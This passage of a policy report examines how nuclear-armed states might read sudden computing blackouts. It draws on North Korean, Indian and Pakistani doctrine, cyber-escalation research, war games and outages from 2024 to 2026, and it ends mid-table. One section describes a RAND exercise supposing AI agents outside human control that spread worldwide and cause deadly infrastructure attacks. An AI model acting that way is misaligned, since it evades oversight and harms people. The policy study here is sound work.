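In a computing failure, much would depend on whether Kim Jong Un had already delegated authority to launch. If he hadn't, the nuclear command organization would have to decide whether it could act without him. If he had done so in a crisis the week before, it would hold that authority, be unable to reach him, and have every reason to think he was dead. Missile units could be even worse off. The Institute for the Study of War points out that North Korea is spreading its weapons among mobile launchers in remote areas, where they could lose touch with central command during a crisis. Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, estimates the arsenal at 60 to 100 weapons and reports that its forces have practiced authenticating orders. That practice is reassuring only if units need an authentic order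 to fire, and their plans may instead tell them to fire without one. Cheon, in *DPRK's NC3 System*, concludes that many questions about the system remain unanswered.

North Korea's military networks have few links to the global internet, so a software failure that spread through the rest of the world might hardly affect them, and Kim could still talk to his generals. But North Korean monitors would hear South Korean and American traffic stop without warning, which could look like preparation for a surprise attack, since forces also go quiet before one. Soldiers at the border might see the lights go out in South Korean towns and conclude that the South was in trouble, or they may take it for a wartime blackout.

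### India and Pakistan

A ballistic missile could fly between India and Pakistan in roughly five to ten minutes, which is too short for the American sequence of satellite detection, radar confirmation and a conference call. Neither country has a network of missile-warning satellites, and Lee suggests that Pakistan's weak early warning may have limited its ability to run a nuclear command center on the American or Russian model. A computing failure would therefore deprive India and Pakistan of less warning than it would the United States or Russia.

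India and Pakistan reduce the risk of a mistaken launch in peacetime by keeping their weapons at lower readiness. Analysts usually describe the warheads as stored apart from the missiles, which would prevent anyone from launching within ten minutes of a screen going blank. This protection is weakening in India, which has been introducing missiles in sealed canisters that can carry a warhead from the start, and has begun sending nuclear-armed submarines to sea. In a crisis, both countries could assemble their weapons and move them out of storage, which would remove the protection when officers were most ready to believe in an attack.

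India promises not to use nuclear weapons first, with an exception for attacks with chemical or biological weapons. A political council under the prime minister must authorize any use of nuclear weapons. When the government published its doctrine in 2003, it said it had approved alternate chains of command for retaliation "in all eventualities", so someone has standing authority to act if New Delhi is destroyed. The government did not say who that is, or how that person would determine whether New Delhi had been destroyed or was only offline.

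Pakistan makes no such promise, because it wants its nuclear weapons to deter India's larger conventional army. The National Command Authority, chaired by the prime minister and heavily influenced by the military, decides on nuclear use. Pakistani officials insist that control stays centralized, even over short-range battlefield weapons. Outsiders have long questioned whether that could last in a war, because a short-range launcher that loses contact may have only hours before Indian troops reach it.

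Pakistan also has good reason to fear decapitation, because its capital and military headquarters are close together and not far from the border. In May 2025, during four days of fighting, India struck an air base beside the headquarters city of Rawalpindi. Pakistan's military said the National Command Authority would meet, and the defense minister then denied that a meeting was planned. The fighting stopped later that day after the two armies' operations directors spoke by telephone. In a general communications failure, Pakistan might have suffered the same strike with no way for the directors to make that call.

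Large power failures alone have not caused a nuclear alarm. In July 2012 a grid collapse in India left about 620 million people without electricity, and in January 2023 almost all of Pakistan lost power for most of a day. Neither government is known to have suspected a first strike. Power cuts are common in both countries, so officers are used to harmless ones, and military communications kept working during both failures.

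#### The missile of March 2022

On the evening of 9 March 2022, India accidentally launched a missile into Pakistan. Pakistani radar picked it up near the Indian town of Sirsa. It first headed toward an Indian firing range, then turned and crossed the border. It flew for less than seven minutes, less than four of them in Pakistani airspace, and came down near Mian Channu, 124 kilometers inside Pakistan. It carried no live warhead and killed nobody. Pakistani officers identified it as a supersonic cruise missile. It was evidently a BrahMos, which India says is for conventional use.

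Pakistan's air defense staff could see the object clearly but could not tell what it carried. They could infer from the circumstances that it was probably not an attack, since there was no crisis and India was unlikely to begin an attack with one missile aimed at a country town. Petrov reasoned the same way about five missiles in 1983, and the reasoning was right both times. Pakistan could also wait for the missile to land, because one conventional missile could not disarm it. Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile back but held off because an initial assessment suggested that something was amiss.

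India could have removed the doubt by calling Pakistan on the two armies' hotline, which was working, yet it made no public statement for two days. It then blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance. In August 2022 it dismissed three air force officers for departing from standard procedures. A 2005 agreement requires the two countries to announce ballistic missile tests in advance, but it doesn't cover cruise missiles, and no one can give advance notice of an accident.

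The accident shows that a government that launches a missile by mistake may withhold information even when its communications work. India presumably wanted to find out what had happened before admitting anything, which is a common instinct but a bad one in a nuclear standoff. If the same missile had crossed the border ten minutes after computers failed in both countries, Pakistani officers might have seen it on one radar or not at all, and would have had to work out the cause of an explosion or a crash without telephones. A maintenance error is very unlikely to coincide with a global failure by chance, but failing computers could themselves cause errors at missile bases.

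### Which arrangements tolerate silence best

The ranking below is a judgment about a sudden failure in ordinary times, in which contact is lost and no sensor reports a missile.

| Rank | State | What lets it wait | What could undo that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Britain, and probably France | A hidden submarine; in Britain, reported checks lasting days | A failure that outlasts the checks, and secret instructions |
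| 2 | India | No-first-use pledge, warheads usually apart from missiles, a large territory | Weapons that are ready to fire, and unknown alternate commanders |
| 3 | China | No-first-use pledge, mobile missiles, central control | Silo missiles and a new warning network meant for quick launch |
| 4 | Pakistan | Low readiness in peacetime, experience with power cuts | No such pledge, little warning, exposed headquarters |
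| 5 | North Korea | Networks that may escape the failure | Fear of decapitation, a law that calls for an immediate strike, possible delegation |

Britain ranks as the safest of the five because its forces gain nothing by hurrying, and a captain who misread the silence would have to remain mistaken through several days of listening and overcome his crew's doubts. The case for ranking it first would be weaker if the old four-hour rule still applied.

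India ranks second, narrowly ahead of China, because it has built fewer of the systems needed to launch before an attack lands, so blank warning screens would put less pressure on its leaders. China's leaders would have more time to consider an American attack than India's would have to consider a Pakistani one, and fifteen years ago China would have ranked ahead. China might regain that position after a few decades of quiet operation, if its officers learn from the faults they find.

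North Korea's ranking rests mostly on what it has published, and its government has an interest in sounding more dangerous than it is. Kim may be far less willing to share control of his weapons than his constitution suggests, in which case most of his forces would not act without him. Pakistan's ranking depends most on when computing fails. In a calm period, its stored warheads might allow it to wait nearly as long as India. But after a week of fighting, with short-range weapons in the field and the hotline down, it could well be the least able of the five to wait.

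## War games on compromised command systems and unattributed cyberattacks

A country's weapons and doctrine affect how long its leaders could safely wait in a blackout, but they don't determine whether the leaders would wait. No government has faced a sudden, unexplained loss of all its computing, so researchers have relied on theory or asked volunteers to play the leaders. Most have studied deliberate attacks on command systems rather than accidents. Their work still applies to accidents, because a government acts on what it believes about the cause and could mistake an accident for an attack.

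### How entanglement could mislead a government

In a conventional war, an attack meant to hamper an enemy's troops could also damage its nuclear command system if the two are entangled. James Acton calls this an "incidental attack". In *For Better or for Worse* (2019), he sees the danger growing between the United States and both Russia and China. Weapons that can reach satellites and command posts have improved, more systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces, cost-cutting has left the American network with fewer backups, and all three countries have plans for attacking an enemy's communications in a conventional war.

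In a 2018 article, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace summarizes, Acton described two ways such an attack could lead to escalation. In the first, "misinterpreted warning", the United States might, for example, wrongly conclude that Russia was disabling the early-warning system to weaken American missile defenses before a nuclear attack. In the second, the "damage-limitation window", a government fears that it must act now because it will soon lose the means to limit the harm from a nuclear war.

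Officials can misjudge both the purpose of a cyber intrusion and who is behind it. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, notes that an intruder who is only spying may look like one preparing an attack, and experts may need more time to tell the difference than a crisis allows. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020) examines the same confusion in a crisis between the United States and China. Malicious software can also spread by accident from a conventional network to a nuclear one, or a third country may be responsible for an intrusion. In February 1998, as the United States prepared to bomb Iraq, intruders broke into American military networks. Because officials already saw Iraq as the enemy, they assumed Baghdad was responsible before they had any evidence, but the culprits were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States.

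Acton also considers accidental blackouts. If a nuclear command system failed because of bad design or old parts, its operators might blame a cyberattack, especially if their superiors would otherwise blame them. A government that believes a skilled attack would leave no trace may suspect one even without evidence. Acton cites Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, who found that the officers he interviewed during the Cold War tended to regard a communications blackout as an attack. Acton considers the example dated, because technology has made such blackouts much rarer and the United States no longer predelegates launch authority.

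Russian specialists disagree about how vulnerable their country's nuclear command systems are to cyberattack. Three of them wrote in a Carnegie Moscow Center report (2017) that hackers probably could not reach the command systems of Russia's long-range nuclear forces, because these are isolated and highly protected. They worried more about the radio links to warning satellites. Sergey Rogov, another Russian scholar, feared that a cyberattack could paralyze the entire command system. If his screens went dark, a general who agreed with Rogov would be quick to suspect Washington, while one who trusted the isolation would probably look for another cause first.

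### Hidden access, and the case for calm

Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, worry most about an intrusion that the victim never notices. Nuclear weapons deter partly because a country can show them off without making them less dangerous, but a secret way into an enemy's command system is useful only until the enemy finds and closes it. If one country can secretly stop another's missiles, neither backs down in a crisis, because the first expects no retaliation and the second thinks its missiles work. At least one would back down if both knew the truth.

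A blackout is different because everyone notices it. Most writers expect a government that discovers an attack on its nuclear command to feel pressure to use its weapons before it loses them. Gartzke and Lindsay think this is plausible, but suggest that such a government might compromise because it had learned that its position was weaker than it thought. They accept that this depends on how people react to risk.

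Gartzke and Lindsay also discuss documents about CANOPY WING, a secret American Cold War program. An East German intelligence officer obtained the documents, allegedly from a NATO source. One of the program's aims was to block Soviet communications immediately before an attack. Gartzke and Lindsay doubt that anyone would have done this without also striking the Soviet missiles, because the Soviets would eventually have recovered and rushed to prepare their weapons.

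An attacker who blinds a country in order to disarm it has to strike while the country is still blind. If nine out of ten such strikes would arrive within two hours of the blackout (an invented figure), two hours without a nuclear explosion would cut the odds of a disarming strike by a factor of 10. A government can therefore gather evidence by waiting, even without working computers. But this only helps if the government can safely wait and would hear about an explosion if one happened.

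Other scholars doubt that cyberattacks are likely to cause escalation. Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan argued in 2019 that cyberattacks are poor tools for escalation and that this explains why none has led to it so far, according to the Saltzman Institute's *Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan in Strategic Studies Quarterly*. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) reviews supporting evidence from studies of past cyberattacks, war games and surveys, which all suggest that cyberattacks are not associated with more violent crises. One explanation is that access to a network is hard to gain and maintain, which makes it difficult to use as a threat. Another is that people react less emotionally to a cyberattack than to a more visible use of force.

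Some researchers have gone further and claimed that cyber operations can calm a crisis. The Institute for Defense Analyses objects that these researchers did not design their studies to test this. Healey and Jervis (2020) think the effect depends on circumstances. In calm periods, they argue, cyberattacks release pressure by giving leaders a nonlethal way to respond to a rival, but this can change quickly when relations worsen.

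The two sides are closer than they first appear. In their later book, *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, Borghard (now publishing as Erica Lonergan) and Shawn Lonergan allow a narrow exception where nuclear, conventional and digital systems depend on one another, which is the situation Acton describes. The record of cyberattacks is reassuring mainly about the kinds that have happened, such as those that cut power in Ukraine and sabotaged an Iranian enrichment plant. No known attack has left a nuclear-armed state without its warning system in a crisis.

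### The shape of the network

Schneider, who directs a war-gaming program at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, thinks both sides have neglected the structure of the networks. A network consists of nodes, such as sensors, computers and command posts, and the links between them. The internet has so many small nodes and alternative routes that it can lose many of them at random and keep working. A network that sends everything through a few large hubs is faster and easier to control, but it can collapse if it loses one hub.

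She combines this with entanglement to predict how a cyberattack might lead to nuclear use.

| | A few large hubs, with few routes | Many small nodes, with many routes |
|---|---|---|
| Shared with conventional forces | Highest chance of inadvertent use | Highest chance of accidental use |
| Separate from conventional forces | Highest chance of deliberate use | Most resilient, but least efficient and most expensive |

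Deliberate use is most likely when an attacker is confident of finding the nuclear network and disabling it for a long time, because the attacker can then strike first and expect little retaliation. Inadvertent use begins with a conventional attack on a shared hub that the victim mistakes for the start of a nuclear attack. Accidental use happens without any government choosing to use nuclear weapons, through something like a misunderstood order or a failed safety mechanism.

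By this account, the United States has made its warning sensors harder to blind by using many of them, but it has concentrated their data processing in a few large centers. Schneider thinks an attack that shut down such a center would be difficult and probably brief. She is more worried about someone altering the data. Operators who don't fully understand how the software produces its results might distrust everything on their screens after even a small manipulation.

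Such distrust could help or harm. An officer who no longer believed his screen would be less likely to act on a false report of missiles, which is largely how the alarms of 1979 and 1980 ended. But he would also disbelieve a screen that correctly showed no missiles. When the computers restarted, officers would again have to decide whether to believe the first picture they saw.

The table is less useful for a general computing failure than for an attack. Many small nodes force an attacker to break into each one separately, but they don't protect against a failure in a program they all run. Schneider recognizes a version of this problem when she warns against buying many sensors from one supplier. The outcomes in her table are also hypotheses, and she doesn't estimate how likely any of them are.

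### An experiment with 580 players

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a war game that tested some of these ideas. Over two years, 580 people played it at places including the Naval War College, Stanford, a nuclear weapons laboratory and sites in Norway and Argentina. They formed 115 teams of four to six, each acting as the cabinet of an invented country, "Our State", in a dispute with an equally strong nuclear-armed neighbor, "Other State". The players chose roles such as head of state and defense minister, agreed on a written plan, picked actions from a list of sixteen and then filled in individual surveys.

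In the first scenario, Other State stirred up an uprising in a border region, claimed the region as its own territory, and threatened to defend it by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the second, Other State had invaded and mobilized its nuclear forces, and the organizers told players that it was considering using nuclear weapons first.

The researchers varied only what each team knew about nuclear command systems. They randomly assigned teams to have an "exploit", a "vulnerability", both or neither. An exploit was a secret way to break into Other State's system, and a vulnerability meant that Other State could break into theirs. The researchers described the two in nearly the same words. An attack using either had a high probability of success and would stop the victim from launching nuclear attacks for an unknown length of time. The researchers admit that a real cyberattack would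 probably be less powerful. They chose an extreme case so that, if players still did not react, the reason could not be that the cyberattack was too weak.

| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Cyberattack on enemy nuclear command, second scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Just over 30%, combined with the row below | 0% |
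| Neither | 28% | Just over 30%, combined with the row above | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 81 percent of all teams put their nuclear forces on alert and 9 percent used them. The teams with only a vulnerability were the least likely to go on alert.

In the first scenario, about 60 percent of the players with only a vulnerability reported that it made them more restrained about nuclear weapons, as did 48 percent in the second. These players did not do what people usually fear from a government worried about its command system, which is to fire before it loses the ability to. Players with an exploit were more aggressive. They tended to trust their own exploit and play down the enemy's, although the two descriptions were almost identical. Many teams with a vulnerability planned to repair it, even though they had learned that nobody knew how. Some teams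 without an exploit included one in their plans.

The exploit also encouraged attacks with other weapons. In the second scenario, 43 teams described plans to destroy or disable Other State's nuclear forces. Twenty relied on the cyberattack alone, nineteen combined it with other means such as air strikes, and only four did not use it.

#### How far the numbers can be trusted

Only nine of the 97 teams that played the second scenario used nuclear weapons, and all nine had an exploit. About half of the 97 teams had one. If exploits made no difference, the chance that all nine would come from that half would be about 1 in 500 (one half to the ninth power), so the link between exploits and nuclear use is unlikely to be a coincidence. The gap between 21 percent and 11 percent, however, amounts to a difference of only two or three teams and could easily be luck.

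No team with only a vulnerability used nuclear weapons in the second scenario, but this is also weaker evidence than it looks, because only a little over 20 such teams played it. Even if the true rate of nuclear use were 1 in 8, a group of that size would include no team that used them about 1 time in 20. The experiment suggests that a rush to use nuclear weapons is uncommon, but it can't establish that it is rare enough to ignore.

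#### A warning about a weakness is not a blackout

The organizers told teams that their command system had a vulnerability. The system never failed during the game, however, so no team lost its view of the enemy or contact with its own forces. A team with a vulnerability also knew who could exploit it, whereas officials in an unexplained blackout would not know whether anyone was responsible.

The players' reasons for restraint might not apply in a real computing failure either. Several wrote that they had held back because they thought their own command system might be compromised. One had "doubts on [whether] our nuclear deterrence was real." A team that expects its missiles not to fire has little reason to order a launch. In a real failure, the American government might still be able to launch after losing its warning data, because its launch links are hardened and could keep working longer.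 The experiment didn't test that situation, so its findings on restraint can't be assumed to apply.

Its findings on predelegation probably apply better. Many teams tried to compensate for their vulnerability by giving launch authority to lower commanders or automatic systems, and some hoped this would also deter the enemy. One team in the first scenario ordered its commanders to retaliate against "either a nuclear attack or successful attack on our NC3", and planned to tell Other State about the order. An accidental computer failure could then have led to a launch. This is the danger of predelegation described in the Pentagon's 1960 study, and North Korea's 2022 law also creates it. These players had every incentive to avoid a nuclear war, and they came up with the arrangement within a few hours.

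### The Robot Insurgency exercises

The research organization RAND has run a game that begins much more like an unexplained global failure. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises, starting in the spring of 2025. The participants played senior American officials at a National Security Council meeting, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. Across the four groups, 17 of the 50 participants were current or former officials and the rest were analysts.

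In the first turn, the officials learned that a huge cyberattack had struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks were under way around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, investigators had traced the attack to AI agents that no one controlled and that were spreading through computers worldwide for unknown reasons.

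Players in every group spent the first turn trying to work out who had done it, and in particular whether China was involved. Their answers led to responses that could not be combined:

| Suspected cause | Response the players favored |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move quickly to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it |
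| An AI agent outside human control | Work rapidly with China to lock down networks and stop it from spreading |

If the United States wrongly blamed China for an attack and mobilized near Taiwan, it would lose China's cooperation, which it needed more than any other country's. Chinese officers, perhaps with failing networks of their own, would see American forces moving and have to guess why. The RAND exercises had no Chinese team, so no player had to interpret the American moves from China's side.

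The RAND players also wanted to know whether more attacks were coming. When they couldn't tell, they leaned toward more aggressive responses and toward preventive measures, even disruptive ones. The possibility of further attacks is a reason to act before they arrive. Schneider and colleagues found that uncertainty made players more cautious in the Our State game, but those players doubted whether their own weapons would work, which is a reason to hold back. In a sudden global loss of computing, leaders would probably have both doubts at once, and neither game shows which would affect their decisions more.

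The players identified a few steps that made sense whatever the cause, so a government would not regret them if it later found that it had blamed the wrong culprit. These included strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and of military command and communications, and cutting off data centers that might be compromised. Players also wanted a channel to Beijing, set up before any crisis, for discussing an AI out of control. One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so the government would need some other secure way to communicate.

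*Infinite Potential* does not mention nuclear weapons or forces. The players wanted ways to deter other countries from exploiting the crisis, and in the second turn they considered countermeasures against the AI as drastic as electromagnetic pulse weapons. The report doesn't record anyone asking what American missile crews should do, or how Russian and Chinese warning centers would interpret the same failures. This omission is striking because the players included former senior officials and the exercise raised the possibility of war with China. It may only reflect the short time available and a scenario that left the warning network untouched, but it suggests that people can easily overlook the nuclear dangers of a computing crisis when so much else is going wrong.

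### What volunteers can show

War games are better for studying how people reason than for predicting how often they would start a war. Nine percent of teams used nuclear weapons, but that figure depends on the scenario, in which an enemy had already invaded and might be about to use nuclear weapons too. The comparison between groups is more reliable because all of them played the same scenario and the researchers assigned the exploits at random.

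A common objection is that volunteers know nobody will die. This could make them reckless or make restraint too easy, since a player who holds back suffers nothing if the enemy fires. Some players had relevant experience, and about 16 percent described themselves as nuclear experts. Expertise did not obviously make teams more cautious. Six of the 48 teams with a nuclear expert used nuclear weapons in the second scenario, compared with three of the other 49, although these numbers are too small to prove much.

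A bigger problem is that the games gave players much more time than a real crisis might allow. Teams in the experiment had about three hours for two scenarios, and RAND's players had two hours for two turns. An American president might have less than ten minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles. The investigators in RAND's game also found the cause within a week of game time, but a missile can fly from Russia to the United States in about half an hour.

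Teams may also be more cautious than a single leader. One player acting as head of government reported being "overruled and impeached" by colleagues for wanting to use nuclear weapons. If each member of a five-person team independently had a 20 percent chance of favoring a launch (an invented figure), a majority would favor it only about 6 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a leader deciding alone. An American president doesn't need anyone's agreement to launch, and in a communications failure he might have few advisers to talk him out of it.

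A closer test than either the experiment or the RAND exercises would put two opposing teams in separate rooms, switch off their displays and telephones without warning, and give each a few minutes to decide what to do with its forces. Some failures would be accidents and others attacks, and the teams would not be told which. The organizers could then count how often each team guessed the cause correctly, and see whether one team's precautions convinced the other that an attack had begun.

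## Recent blackouts: accidents of 2024 and 2026, and attacks that began with one

Real outages are the closest thing to such a test. Some were accidents and others began an attack, and people usually had to guess which before anyone explained the cause. Officers in a future blackout will judge it partly by what caused these earlier ones.

### One faulty file, July 2024

The American company CrowdStrike makes security software that monitors computers for signs of intrusion. At 04:09 Greenwich time on 19 July 2024, it sent its customers a small data file as a routine update. The file required the program to check 21 values, but the program had only 20. It tried to read the missing value from memory outside its input data, and because the program runs in the core of Windows, this error crashed the whole computer. Many computers restarted, loaded the same file and crashed again.

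CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the file had disabled 8.5 million computers, less than 1 percent of those running Windows. Airlines canceled more than 5,000 flights that day, hospitals postponed operations, and emergency call centers in several American states had trouble answering calls. Staff had to repair many machines by hand, so recovery took days.

At about 05:30, some 80 minutes after the first crashes, CrowdStrike sent its customers an alert that linked the crashes to its own software. Its chief executive, George Kurtz, announced at about 09:45 that the cause was a faulty update and that nobody had attacked the company. American and Australian cybersecurity officials also said that day that they saw no sign of an attack. CrowdStrike published its full technical explanation on 6 August.

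Customers could check Kurtz's statement themselves by deleting the file and watching the computer start normally, and thousands of technicians in different countries did so. Their results were much better evidence than a press statement. They did not completely rule out sabotage, because an attacker can hide malicious code in a vendor's update, as Russian intelligence did with the American software company SolarWinds in 2020. But people now knew which product had failed and how to fix it, which would have been enough to calm most officers.

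The first hours were more confusing because part of Microsoft's cloud service in the central United States had failed the previous evening for an unrelated reason. Some airlines were already having problems when CrowdStrike released its file, and many early reports treated the two failures as one.

Russia and China largely escaped the 2024 CrowdStrike outage. Few Chinese organizations bought the company's software, and the outage in China mostly affected foreign companies and international hotel chains. In Russia, sanctions and a government campaign to replace foreign software had left few customers for an American security company, especially one that had blamed Russian intelligence for hacking the Democratic Party in 2016. Russian officials presented the outage as proof that the campaign was wise. A failure that hit airports and hospitals in the West but largely spared its two main rivals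 would have looked sinister to anyone who did not know how few organizations in those countries used CrowdStrike.

### A week of failures in November 2026

The next cluster had several causes, and some took much longer to find. Just after 8 p.m. in New York on 11 November 2026, Microsoft's systems automatically moved traffic from its Teams chat service to servers that also handled Outlook email. This set off a bug that had been in the company's data centers for four months, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026). Servers ran out of memory and failed. Other automated systems then sent the traffic to servers that seemed healthy, which triggered the bug there too.

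Microsoft did not realize it had a serious problem until 11:30 the next morning, and it took another 15 hours to begin deploying a fix. At the worst point, more than 80 percent of the servers behind Outlook were unresponsive. Engineers tried undoing recent updates, but this did not help because the bug predated them. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the outage reached 74 countries. Microsoft explained the fault to its customers late on 15 November, four days after the outage began.

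The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, had its own failure on 13 November. FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* puts the start at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time. In its first public statement, the FAA reported communication problems at several control centers and ordered every flight in the country to stay on the ground. In *FAA Orders Ground Stop For All Flights Across The U.S*, Altman and Rogoway (2026) wrote that it was unclear whether the cause was internal or external. By 4:53 p.m. they had added that, according to two law enforcement officials who spoke to CNN, preliminary reports pointed away from a cyberattack.

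Flights resumed at 8:25 p.m. Ten minutes later the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told reporters there had been no cyberattack. When they pressed him, he said, "There's nothing completely certain right now," according to ABC News' *FAA ground stop live updates* (2026). The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, blamed old switches, routers and copper lines, and said none of the new equipment had gone down.

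Four days later the FAA stopped installing new routers because one had overwhelmed the network, as Richardson (2026) reported in *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure*. On 1 December the head of the FAA told Congress that technicians had installed the router on a flawed fiber optic line, according to Scripps News' *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* (2026). Aero Crew News' *FAA Chief Details How Arkansas Router Installation Triggered Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) places the line in El Dorado, Arkansas. Duffy's explanation was partly right, since the flood of data had overloaded an older system, but it left out the new router that started the flood. He was also asking Congress for $50 billion to replace the old equipment, which gave him a reason to blame it.

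Two more failures came after the weekend. On 16 November a problem at JPMorgan Chase delayed transactions at several large American banks, and the company blamed a "software bug". On 17 November NSANet went down. It is the classified internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. Al-Monitor's *NSA’s secret communications system suffers hourslong outage* (2026) reports that the network was out from early morning into the afternoon, after several interruptions in the previous month.

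The NSA said that it had "experienced temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance" and that its most important capabilities were still working. Al-Monitor's source had seen no evidence that the outage was planned. Both accounts could be true if an unplanned failure occurred during planned maintenance, but an outsider reading them that afternoon would have had some reason for doubt.

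| Outage | Start | First explanation | Later explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | 04:09 Greenwich time, 19 July 2024 | About 80 minutes later, to customers: its own software | 18 days later: the mismatch between 21 and 20 values |
| Microsoft 365 | Just after 8 p.m., 11 November 2026 | Problem recognized after more than 15 hours | Four days later: a bug dating from July |
| FAA | About 3:30 p.m., 13 November | Within 83 minutes: probably no cyberattack. That evening: old equipment | Four days later: a new router. After 18 days: a flawed fiber line as well |
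| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | A software bug | No further detail by 18 November |
| NSANet | Early on 17 November | That afternoon: routine maintenance | The same day: security patches |

None of the explanations whose timing is known came within the half hour a missile from Russia would take to arrive, even though telephones were working and large companies had strong commercial reasons to hurry.

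### Who suspected an attack

By 17 November some of President Trump's allies were asking questions. Senator Josh Hawley told reporters that if it was all a coincidence, it was "the greatest coincidence in the history of the world", according to The Straits Times' *As string of tech outages raises alarm, Trump says everything is ‘fine’* (2026). Senator Jack Reed also wanted a better explanation. Politics gave another reason for suspicion, as the United States was in a stalemated war with Iran and Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen two days later.

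Reporting on the NSANet outage was calmer from the start. Shortly after noon that day, DiMolfetta (2026), in *Classified NSA communications network down, people familiar say*, reported that there was no immediate sign of a cyberattack and that the outage might be connected to software upgrades. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, said the government had "zero evidence" of hostile activity in any of the outages and that they had different causes.

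Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, came closer to naming a common cause. He said organizations were rushing to repair and upgrade their systems at the same time, and the systems did not always come back as expected. He attributed the NSA's outage to patches for a flaw found with AI in October. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, gave much the same explanation in ABC News' *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (2026). His agreement carries more weight than another official's would, because he sees intelligence and has no stake in protecting the administration.

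Clayton's theory fits the NSA well and the FAA loosely, since the FAA was replacing old equipment rather than patching a newly found flaw. It does not really fit Microsoft, where the trigger was an automatic change in traffic. JPMorgan's two-word explanation is consistent with almost any cause. The week's events were therefore probably part coincidence and part shared pressure, rather than an attack or one common fault.

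The coincidence was also smaller than it seemed to Hawley. Once two enormous outages had made news, reporters noticed lesser ones. ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) includes trouble signing in to Marriott's website and problems reported by a few thousand of Apple's hundreds of millions of users. Suppose, using invented figures, that 200 organizations are prominent enough for an outage to make such a list, and that each has one a year at a random time. The chance of at least one outage is about 42 percent on a given day and about 3 percent on each of four given working days in a row, so a run of that length would occur several times a year. It is still surprising that Microsoft and the FAA had such severe failures within two days.

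#### Nuclear forces during the outages

Strategic Command and NORAD appear to have said nothing publicly about alert levels or effects on nuclear systems during that week in November. Their silence is weak evidence that nothing happened, because they rarely discuss either subject. But the many hobbyists who track military flights would probably have noticed a large movement of bombers or command aircraft.

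It is reasonable to ask whether two of the outages affected the nuclear system. NORAD watches aircraft over the United States partly through radars it shares with the FAA, and nobody has said publicly whether the failure in Arkansas interrupted their data. The NSA produces the codes that authenticate nuclear orders. An outage on its office network would not have stopped an order, since the codes are already in safes and on the president's card. But the outage could have made it harder for analysts to look for signs of foreign military preparations, and a warning officer whose own screens had failed that morning would have wanted to know about any such signs.

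### Outages that opened an attack

Early on 24 February 2022, as Russian forces invaded Ukraine, tens of thousands of modems lost their connection to KA-SAT, a communications satellite owned by the American company Viasat. Ukraine's armed forces and police used the service, as did homes and businesses across Europe. Viasat detected hostile traffic from about 03:02 GMT, within minutes of the first missile strikes. The European Union later said the attack took place an hour before the invasion, possibly because it was timing a different step in the operation.

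The damage spread beyond Ukraine. A German wind turbine company lost remote contact with about 5,800 turbines, which kept generating electricity but could no longer report faults. Much like the missile crews at Warren in 2010, an engineer in the company's control room saw that many machines had stopped responding. An attack was the obvious explanation only because of the news from Ukraine.

Viasat reported a "cyber event" four days after the attack and published a fuller account at the end of March. The European Union, Britain and the United States formally blamed Russia on 10 May, 75 days after the attack. It is uncertain how much the attack hurt Ukraine. A senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official first called it a huge loss of communications, but later said the army had mainly used other links, with the satellite as a backup.

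#### Iran and Venezuela

Israel opened its war with Iran on 13 June 2025 by attacking air defenses, among other targets. Israeli officials said that aircraft and drones, including drones smuggled into Iran in advance, had destroyed radars and missile launchers. The destruction was physical, and there is no good evidence that a national power or communications failure came first. Iran itself restricted the internet that day and cut it almost completely on 18 June, saying it wanted to stop Israeli cyberattacks.

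The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that no Iranian fighters had flown and that Iran's air defense missile systems did not seem to have detected the American aircraft. He credited Cyber Command with supporting the mission but did not say what it had done. Stealth bombers, decoys and nine days of Israeli strikes could explain much of the Iranian failure without any hacking.

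On 3 January 2026, part of Caracas lost power as American forces arrived to capture Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro. Trump said the lights were off because of "a certain expertise that we have". Caine said Space Command and Cyber Command had helped to clear a path for the aircraft. News organizations later cited officials who described a cyberattack on the power supply, but Venezuelan authorities reported physical damage to substations. Both could have contributed, and no published evidence shows which cut power to which part of the city.

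The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Caine was more direct this time and said that Cyber Command and Space Command had moved first, to disrupt Iran's ability to see, communicate and respond. Internet traffic in Iran also fell to a few percent of its normal level, but that on its own is weak evidence of American hacking, because the Iranian government had itself cut the internet during protests in January and during the previous war.

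| Start of the operation | What officials said | What is still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Iran, 13 June 2025 | Israel destroyed radars and launchers with aircraft and drones | Whether cyberattacks made the radars easier to hit |
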